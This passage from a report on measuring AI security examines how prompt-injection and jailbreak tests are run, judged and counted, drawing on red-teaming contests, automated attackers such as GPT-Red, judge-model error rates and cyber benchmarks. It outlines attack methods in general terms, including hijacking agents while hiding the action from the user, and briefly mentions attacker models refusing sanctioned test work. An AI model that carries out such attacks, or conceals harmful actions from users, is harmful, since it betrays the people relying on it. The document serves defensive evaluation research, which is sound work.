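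Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, in 945 contests total. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) A test that allowed only one attempt would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure and given little hint that Gemini was the weakest.

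Fifteen attempts would succeed more often than one by luck alone, so the researchers also compared two attackers with the same number of tries on three scenarios. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while the one that could not see them won none, so learning mattered far more than repetition in this test.

Defenders can learn too. In another set of contests, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. A refund assistant that treats every email as the first from that sender lacks this advantage, so a test that resets the assistant each time will overstate the risk to a company whose system remembers earlier emails.

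The choice of attacker model also affects which weaknesses are found. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, although they also had three times as many contests. Attacker models sometimes refuse to write an attack, which lowers the success rate without making the target safer.

### What a quarter of a million human attempts found

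The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test in late 2025, with support from AI companies and government institutes. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models through prompt injection, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

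Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attacker had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to its user. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, and despite the low rate, people found a working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

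For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and hadn't levelled off when the contest ended. If Gray Swan had stopped halfway, it would have reported about the same success rates but missed about half of the successful attacks. A steady success rate per attempt therefore doesn't mean that testers have found most of the attacks that work.

The contestants had some advantages over real criminals, since they could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action to trigger. A few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a contest with the same number of attempts but without them might have made every model look safer.

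Attacks transferred mainly from more robust models to weaker ones. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Only 44 attacks came from Opus, and contestants may have inflated the transfer rates because they could copy their own successful attacks from one model to another. But Jain and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry when they replayed saved attacks. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, compared with only 6 of 114 in the other direction.

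Many static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks, are less informative than they look. If the list consists of attacks that once worked on weak models, a strong model will pass whether or not it has weaknesses of its own. Attacks developed on the strongest available model make a better list, but they still can't replace attacks developed on the target itself.

### Human and automated attackers in late 2026

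In 2025, humans as a group clearly outperformed the automated search. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI model that appears to have reversed that result. They trained it to attack a varied group of defender models that were learning to resist it at the same time, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

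The researchers then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Gray Swan scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the work.

The real gap is probably smaller. Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a success for the humans if anyone managed it. Dziemian and colleagues report that contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the smallest share for any model, so as a group they broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios it faced. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, and it could practise on the target before submitting its final attack. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without practice, and it improved significantly once it could try out its attacks.

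An automated attacker that easily beats the average contestant changes what counts as a serious test. GPT-Red can repeat its work on every new version of a model, which would be impractical for any team of people. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An operator who counted only the attempts on the live agent would have badly underestimated the effort behind the attack.

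Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries. AI companies still pay for human attackers. Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for a new version. In attacks on live computer systems, OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) found that autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while human-guided attacks could be quieter.

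Repetition can make a test look more thorough than it was. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. In the Gray Swan data, for example, 63 near-identical attacks that worked on nine models came from a single template. *AutoPI* tries to avoid this by steering its attacker through a taxonomy of attacks. Testers should report how many distinct methods they used to achieve their successes, as well as the number of successes.

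OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate on the copied scenarios then fell below 4%. All the human attacks from the 2025 contest also failed, though the judge had wrongly marked one as a success. These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists both sets of attacks, but weaker evidence that it resists other attackers, because the human attacks were by then a fixed set and GPT-Red had finished its own training before it attacked GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help them train stronger attackers.

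### Token budgets and harnesses

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an AI agent can use when it attacks a network. Until late 2025 the cap seldom mattered much, because agents tended to get stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with newer models. AISI and the security company Irregular gave these models much higher token limits than usual, and the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

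The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but costs five times as much. A single run at the 50-million limit cost AISI only about $10 on average, but large budgets become expensive when testing many models on many tasks, with repeats.

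AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, argues that if success is still rising when a test ends, the score is only a lower bound. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have suggested that the simulated company was safe from all of them. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving on the institute's ranges at the 100-million-token limit.

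Low token caps can also hide how fast attackers are improving, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete came from tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million, the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A defender who used the 4.7-month figure to plan security spending was relying partly on AISI's choice of cap.

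AISI thinks more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see what happens. On a benchmark of health questions, where such feedback is scarce, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget.

The harness can affect an attack's success as much as the budget does. Jain and colleagues organized a public contest in which all entrants used the same model but wrote their own harnesses, and the best attacker's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than the worst's. Results from a bare model are therefore a poor guide to what a competent attacker could do with that model.

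The consulting firm Booz Allen ran into this problem with its Cyber Weapon Index. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the firm had 18 models look for flaws in software and try to break into a test network. Each model controlled an attacking computer directly, without a harness. Its index score was the average of its marks on the two tasks. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points and was the only model that could reliably take over the network. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13.

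Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and found that its performance "rivaled" that of Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, points out that this is a problem for the index. The index would have badly misled a company that blocked only the top few models or assumed that attackers with weaker ones would fail.

A defender shouldn't treat the harness result as a measurement of how much a harness adds. Booz Allen didn't publish a score for the combination or say how many runs it rests on, so "rivaled" could cover anything from a near tie to a few good attempts. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, complains that the report also leaves out costs, which help determine whether criminals would bother. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, and its press release (2026) announced the index together with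 a new product for defending against AI attackers. None of this makes the finding wrong, and the spread in the Jain contest makes a large harness effect plausible.

By late October the index covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, and Booz Allen (2026) was still testing them without a harness. This is a reasonable way to compare the models themselves but a poor way to decide which ones are too weak to worry about. Some models also refused to attack because Booz Allen lacked special permission from their developers, and defenders can't infer from a refusal what the same model could do for someone with that permission.

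### How much effort is enough, and how to report it

Testers have to stop at some point, and they can't prove that another day would have found nothing. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which means raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. This rule is sensible for a single attacker, but it doesn't cover attackers who work differently. For example, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues levelled off at 69% on a set of tasks, all of which people could solve. Testers should see at least two quite different methods level off, preferably including human experts, before they treat a plateau as a property of the defence.

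Another approach is to base the token budget on what the attack is worth. The earlier condition for a profitable attack, qV > c, means that the value of a success, V, must exceed c/q, the average cost of achieving one. AISI and Irregular suggest tracking this average cost as the token budget grows. It usually falls at first, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already failed. A rational attacker would stop roughly where the cost is lowest.

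The same formula gives a rough budget for a test in which every attack fails. If n independent attempts all fail, the chance of success, q, is probably below about 3/n, as with the clean runs discussed earlier. The average cost of a success is then probably above nc/3, or a third of what the testers spent. To show that a fraudster would lose money on each £200 refund, testers would need to spend about £600 on attempts that all fail. If one working email could extract fifty refunds before anyone noticed, V would be £10,000 and the test would have to cost about £30,000. Attempts that build on earlier ones aren't independent, so testers should count each complete attack campaign, started from scratch, as one attempt.

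If a defence makes honest users send more queries, testers can use that increase to set the attacker's budget. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) considers defences that deliberately worsen a model's answers so that rivals can't use them to train a cheap copy. Honest users then have to ask more often to get a correct answer, and the paper proposes giving the attacker at least as many extra queries. By the same reasoning, if the refund filter rejects so many genuine claims that customers have to write twice on average, testers should give a fraudster at least two emails for every one allowed before.

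Testers need to report their budget in units that readers can interpret. *Render Before Reading* (2026) does this well for human attackers. Seven experts spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. When anyone can join, raw query counts can make a test look more demanding than it was, because some participants just use the free access for ordinary questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which offered up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests, therefore counted queries only from people whose messages the defence refused more than 5% of the time.

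For automated attacks, testers should report the attacker model, its harness, the token or query limit, the number of separate runs, and whether the attacker could learn from the target's replies. They should also say whether they adapted the attack to this defence or reused a method from elsewhere.

A single success rate does not show how quickly the successes came. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows a method from medical statistics, where researchers record how long each patient survives and treat those still alive at the end of a trial as unfinished cases. In an attack experiment, testers can record how many attempts each goal took and treat the remaining goals as "not yet" achieved. For the refund assistant, they might report that they had achieved none of 20 goals after ten emails each, two after 50 and five after 200. The engineers would learn that the filter stops casual fraudsters,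 that persistent ones get through, and that the count was still rising when the testers stopped.

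## How success is judged and verified

Jailbreak tests seldom have a record as definite as the refund test's payment log to show whether an attack succeeded. A model asked how to make a poison might refuse, give full instructions, or write something menacing but useless. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), early studies often counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a menacing but useless answer scored the same as full instructions. Language models now usually act as the judges. They are much cheaper than experts, but they also make mistakes.

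### How a judge's errors change the success rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

If the true success probability is α, genuine successes make up a share α of all attacks, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the other 1 − α, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. On average, therefore,

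expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, A and B. Attacks on each succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured attack success rates (ASRs) are 46% and 60%. The table shows the error rates that produce this result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
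| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on A than on B, and it counts more failed attacks as successes on B than on A. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Running more trials wouldn't correct these errors and would only make testers more confident that B is weaker.

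False positives distort the measured attack success rate most when attacks rarely succeed. If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and a new filter cuts the true success probability from 10% to 1%, the expected measured rate falls only from 18% to 10.8%. The filter has stopped nine in ten of the attacks that used to work, but it appears to have stopped fewer than half. More than 90% of the remaining reported successes are false.

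### Correcting the rate

Testers who know a judge's error rates can work backwards to α. Subtracting FPR from both sides of the formula leaves α × (TPR − FPR) on the right, so

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B, so the apparent difference between them disappears.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. People have to estimate a judge's error rates by labelling a sample of responses, which adds uncertainty. Suppose system A's 46% came from 100 attacks, and testers measured the judge on another 100 genuine successes and 100 failures. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% interval for α of about 31% to 69%, almost twice as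 wide as the interval around the raw ASR. When few attacks succeed, most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its FPR, so people should spend most of their labelling time on failed attacks.

The correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes a judge better than random guessing. A judge that flags 50% of successes and 45% of failures barely meets this condition, and dividing by the difference of 0.05 turns a two-point error in the ASR into a 40-point error in α. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero.

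Testers can also make a comparison worse by borrowing error rates from another system. If they measured the judge's error rates only on system A and applied them to B, they would estimate B's true success probability at (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The false gap between the systems would grow from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case with judges that marked exam answers. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 for one model's answers but by only 0.09 for another's. A correction that used shared error rates confidently ranked two models in the wrong order.

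*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, argues that a reported rate of zero can't be corrected without human labels. The judge in that study recognized only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. Even if 5% of attacks worked, a judge that caught a fifth of successes and had no false positives would report none in 100 trials about 37% of the time.

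### How much judges' errors vary

Judges' errors differ between targets in practice, not just in the invented example of systems A and B. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for compliance, a mistake they seldom made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, so which model looked weaker depended on the judge.

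The attack method can also affect how accurately success is judged. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may cause the target to give confused or invented answers. Chouldechova and colleagues note that commonly used judges can count such answers as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, and people rated 6,642 of the answers for harmfulness. Four widely used judges then scored a balanced sample, on which random guessing would be right half the time. On average, they did only slightly better than that. One of them, the classifier from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, correctly judged about 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unmodified harmful requests, and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

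Mu reported a much more favourable result in September 2026. The same HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 88% of 400 answers. The best of the six judges, JADES, agreed on 92.3% and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. It splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each, and it did better than judges that give a single overall verdict.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mu's second dataset also left out refusals and JADES judged 95% of it correctly. The studies also used different attacks, targets and standards. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for instance, counted malicious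 code that wouldn't run as harmful if the model had tried to comply. Mu also cautions that each of the two datasets came from a team that had proposed one of the judges. A judge's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new target.

An ASR can be nearly right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. On Mu's second dataset of 330 answers, 73 of them genuine successes, the judge from JailbreakBench classified 85.5% of the answers correctly. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 successes, of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. These errors partly cancel out, so the reported rate of 26% is close to the true 22%. But engineers who read the 85 "successful" attacks to find weaknesses to fix would waste more than a third of their effort on attacks that had failed.

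### Attacks that exploit the judge

An attacker that uses a judge's scores to improve its attacks may find answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful instead of attacks that work on the target. Best-of-N, for example, tries many versions of a request, each with small random changes, and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful. If the judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will count at least one of 100 harmless answers as a success. The coin-flip study allowed up to 10,000 tries per request.

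In one comparison in that study, Best-of-N had the highest raw ASR of all the attacks but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. They multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add back real successes that the judge missed, so it tends to understate the true rate.

By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, which is 22%. Its text, however, gives the harmful share as 78%. Even if 78% is correct, more than a fifth of the flags were false.

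Other attacks use the judge's verdicts more directly, as a signal to optimize. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed. This evidence is limited, because the sample contained only flagged answers and harmfulness was already fairly high at the start. Adding more judges isn't a dependable remedy, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Collecting several flagged answers for each goal, instead of stopping at the first, did help. When Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, they manually checked all their attacks to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

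### Test goals that aren't harmful

Even a judge that detects compliance perfectly will produce a misleading success rate if compliance does no harm. The jailbreak comparison with 160 prompts reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten political prompts clearly asked for something OpenAI forbade, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered eight of the ten could have broken the policy anywhere from zero to eight times, depending on which prompts it answered and how the borderline ones are classified.

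Harmless goals can also make a bad defence look good. Suppose that 30 of the 100 emails in the refund test ask for money the company owes, because whoever wrote them misread the refund policy. An assistant that pays those 30 claims and no others has made no mistakes, but its ASR is 30%. If the company then installs a filter that blocks all 100 emails, the ASR falls to zero, but the filter's only effect is to deny valid claims.

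Testers can look for this problem by submitting the goals without any attack. In the 160-prompt comparison, models complied with 80% to 94% of the unmodified prompts in some categories, such as adult content. A rate that high could mean the model is very unsafe, but it is also a good reason to have someone who knows the policy read the prompts.

Removing prompts that are hard to judge can make judges more accurate, but it also changes what the test measures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that keeping the 41 most consistently judged of its 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But if subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, a test made up of easily judged prompts will be less informative about how well a model resists requests for propaganda.

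### Proof that an attack on software worked

When the target is ordinary software, testers can often run the attack and observe the effect. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses this approach on 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. An AI agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw.

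Testers run the input on two versions of the program, one from before the repair and one from after. Both versions contain sanitizers, checks that stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory. The attack succeeds only if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. An input that crashes both doesn't count, because it has probably triggered a different flaw.

The best agents solved about 20% of CyberGym tasks in 2025. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) analysed a run in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks. The paper compared the crashes with the original crash reports. Of the 1,286 inputs that passed, 89 seemed to trigger a different flaw and 10 left too little evidence to tell. Excluding these 99 inputs lowers the score to 78.8%.

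In a task based on the HarfBuzz font library, for example, the agent's input crashed a part of the program unrelated to the described flaw. The input passed because the developers had also happened to fix that bug between the two versions. The test can also wrongly reject inputs. Twenty that appeared to trigger the right flaw failed because they crashed the repaired version too, and in some tasks the original repair was incomplete.

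Some of the mistakes came from the tasks. Ding and Wu judged the materials inconsistent in 338 of the 1,507 tasks. In 110 of these, the description and the official repair both concerned a different flaw from the one in the crash report. Among the inputs that passed those tasks, 40% seemed to trigger the wrong flaw, compared with 3.7% where the materials looked consistent. An AI reviewer made many of these decisions and nobody has independently validated them, so the 78.8% is an estimate.

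Whether an attack that triggers the wrong flaw counts as a success depends on the claim being tested. The agent has still found a real weakness, and Wang and colleagues discovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete patches through their work on CyberGym. But a defender measuring how reliably agents can turn a published description into a working attack should exclude such cases.

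A crash also doesn't show that an attacker could steal data or take control. For that, testers can put a long random string where only a successful intruder should be able to read it, and ask the agent to return it. Guessing the string is practically impossible, so a correct answer proves that the agent obtained it, though not how. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents attack programs without seeing the source code, therefore combines retrieval with a manual check of each agent's actions. The researchers reject a run if the agent got in directly through the test environment or used a command feature that the program already offered. (An agent might also attack the scoring system, which is a matter of how secure the test is.)

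An agent can mistake a bug in its own code for a flaw in the target. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical benchmark in which an agent writes a small program to feed inputs to its target. A memory error in that program makes it crash, and the agent reports a flaw in the target. If the scorer checks only for a crash, the agent gets credit for a vulnerability in its own code. Testers can prevent this by running the submitted input on a clean copy of the target, without any of the agent's code. The same precaution would spare software maintainers some false vulnerability reports.

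### Silent failures in prompt-injection tests

Automatic checks can be precise and still check the wrong thing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, September 2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark and found four defects that produced believable numbers without any error message. Shaw then built a new harness to prevent them.

| Defect | What went wrong | How the new harness prevents it |
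|---|---|---|
| Undelivered attacks | 39 of 43 hostile instructions never reached the agent, but the test still counted them as attacks | The run stops unless the instruction is somewhere the agent's task requires it to look |
| Loose success condition | Any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as a success, even if the user's task required that tool | The details must match the attacker's goal, such as the address on an email |
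| Confused false-alarm rate | Missing files, and models that couldn't use tools, counted as a defence blocking legitimate work | Each scenario has the files and data it needs, and a separate test checks that the model can use tools |
| No detailed records | The test saved only overall percentages | The harness saves every tool call, its details and the result |

Shaw measured the effect of the loose success condition by scoring the same 258 attack runs under the old and corrected rules. The attack success rate (ASR) was 21.7% under the old rule and 1.2% under the corrected one, a difference due entirely to the scoring. Correcting the third defect lowered the false-alarm rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

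The largest change was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose attack success rate fell from a previously reported 62.8% to zero. The model read the hostile instructions in 41 of 43 scenarios and never followed them. This comparison is less controlled than the one on identical runs, since most of the attacks had never reached an agent in the old test. The result also doesn't prove that the model is safe, because zero successes in 43 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%, and Shaw used only static attacks.

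The loose success condition made the agents look weaker than they were, but undelivered attacks can make them look stronger. Suppose none of the 43 attacks in a test succeeds, but only four were delivered. The result then rules out only true success probabilities above about 53%, yet a company could take it as a reason to spend nothing on defences.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it can't use tools. One small model in Shaw's study failed all ten simple tool-use tasks, so no injected instruction could have made it send an email. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable instead of calling it secure. The audit covered only one benchmark, which Shaw doesn't name, so it can't show how common these defects are in others.

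### What testers should check and report

If an attack has a visible effect, such as an entry in the payment log, testers should check that effect directly. They should also confirm that the refund assistant read each email and save enough detail for someone else to rescore the runs.

If success depends on judgement, testers should define success in writing before the test. People should then label a random sample of the results without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include attacks the judge counted as failures. Labelling only the flagged answers, as the coin-flip researchers did to save money, can't reveal how many successes the judge missed.

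Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and attack method. The number of labels this requires grows quickly. With two filters and three attack methods, measuring a judge on 100 successes and 100 failures for each combination would take 1,200 labels. If that is too many, it is better to compare fewer combinations than to pool the labels and assume that the judge makes the same errors on every combination.

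Testers can sometimes reduce the need for judgement by redesigning the goal. To find out whether the refund assistant leaks customers' addresses, for example, they could add fictional customers with unique addresses to the database and have a program search the replies for those addresses. The program would find every exact copy, so people would need to read only a sample of the remaining replies, in case the assistant had disclosed an address in some other form.

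## How attempts are counted and what results are compared with

Even with a perfect judge, testers can get very different success rates from the same attacks, depending on what they count. In March and April 2025, contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to misbehave in 44 specified ways. Gray Swan (2025), which ran the contest, divided the number of successful attacks by the number of chats and got rates from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. But contestants got every model to misbehave in all 44 ways, so all 22 models would have scored 100% if Gray Swan had counted how many of the 44 ways succeeded at least once.

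Five contestants each reached every goal, tying at 924 different successes, one for each of the 44 behaviours on each of the 21 models.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. As with the clean runs discussed earlier, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

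1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If p is 1% and the attacker tries 392 times, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

| Chance per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The choice of K can hide real differences. A filter that cuts an attack's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 1% looks almost useless after 392 attempts, even though it makes a fraudster send about ten times as many emails for each success. After a single attempt, a system that fails 1% of the time looks nearly as safe as one that fails 0.1% of the time.

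Defenders should choose K to match the attacker they expect. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each with a state-backed team that tries thousands of variations on one target. For the phishing campaign, the useful figure is the expected number of victims, which is p multiplied by the number of people reached. For the state-backed team, it is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

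A company can sometimes limit K, the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each fraudulent email has a 1% chance of fooling the refund assistant, a fraudster who can send a hundred has a 63% chance of success. Blocking each sender after three suspicious emails cuts that to 3%. The rule helps much less if the fraudster can easily open new email accounts.

### Generation Exploitation and Greedy Coordinate Gradient

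Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which two jailbreaks had very different numbers of chances to succeed. In it, Huang and colleagues compared their method, Generation Exploitation, with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) on Llama 2 13B. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how the model picks its words, including how random the choice is, without rewording the harmful request. The researchers tried 49 settings and collected eight answers at each, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge then decided whether that answer counted as a success. For GCG, the researchers revised each prompt for 500 steps but collected only one answer to the final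 version.

So 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while 0.31 is the chance that a single answer is. A request with a 1% chance per answer would nearly always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and a failure for GCG. If GCG had a 31% chance on every request, six answers per request would have raised its score to 0.89 (1 − 0.69⁶). The chances surely varied between requests, so GCG would probably have needed more than six, but the gap between the two scores is still weak evidence that Generation Exploitation is the stronger attack.

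Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would score GCG on 392 of the 500 prompts it produces as it runs. A defender who cares about how much computing an attack takes could instead give both methods the same computing budget. Generation Exploitation might well do better under that test, since GCG needs a huge number of queries to build a single prompt, but the published scores don't show whether it would.

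Huang and colleagues also claimed that some settings made the models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this on two sizes of Llama 2 by collecting 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings became more random.

This happened because randomness spread the successes over more requests. A model that always complies with the same two requests out of ten and refuses the rest scores 20% however many times the attacker tries. A model with a 20% chance of complying with each request on each try will almost certainly comply with all ten at least once within 49 tries. The actual change was less extreme. Success became less likely for many requests, but for others it went from practically no chance to a small one, which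 adds up over 49 tries.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts

Success rates at several values of K show how much repeated attempts help an attacker, which a single rate does not. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

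VentureBeat mistakenly describes the same three figures as results from coding environments. They come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. In Anthropic's separate coding test, an adaptive attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when Opus 4.5 used extended thinking. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. A company choosing a coding assistant from VentureBeat's figures would have thought Opus 4.5 far more vulnerable than Anthropic's coding test found.

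VentureBeat also compares the 4.7% with 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's o1 in one row of a table, though it concedes that differences in method make direct comparison difficult. The GPT-5 figure comes from tests that outside firms ran before OpenAI patched the model, and the o1 figure is for malicious code.

If every goal in the Gray Swan benchmark had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, and attempts were independent, the formula would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates were slightly lower after ten attempts (33.6%) and much lower after a hundred (63%), most likely because some goals are much harder than others. An easy goal is soon achieved, and further attempts on it don't add to the number of goals achieved, while a hundred attempts on a hard goal can all fail.

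A simple model fits the results well. Suppose that 63% of goals have a 7.5% chance per attempt and the other 37% are impossible.

| Attempts | Reported | Same chance for every goal | 63% of goals at 7.5%, the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

A good fit doesn't prove that the remaining 37% of goals are impossible. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, the results up to a hundred attempts would look almost the same, but after 10,000 attempts the attacker would have achieved about 86% of all goals instead of 63%.

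Near-identical attempts would produce a similar pattern, because if one fails the others probably will too. The benchmark draws on a fixed collection of attacks that had worked on several models, so some overlap is likely. An attacker that learns from each refusal can also do better than the formula predicts, because its later attempts are better than its first.

### Attempts and scenarios in a 2026 test

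Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards.

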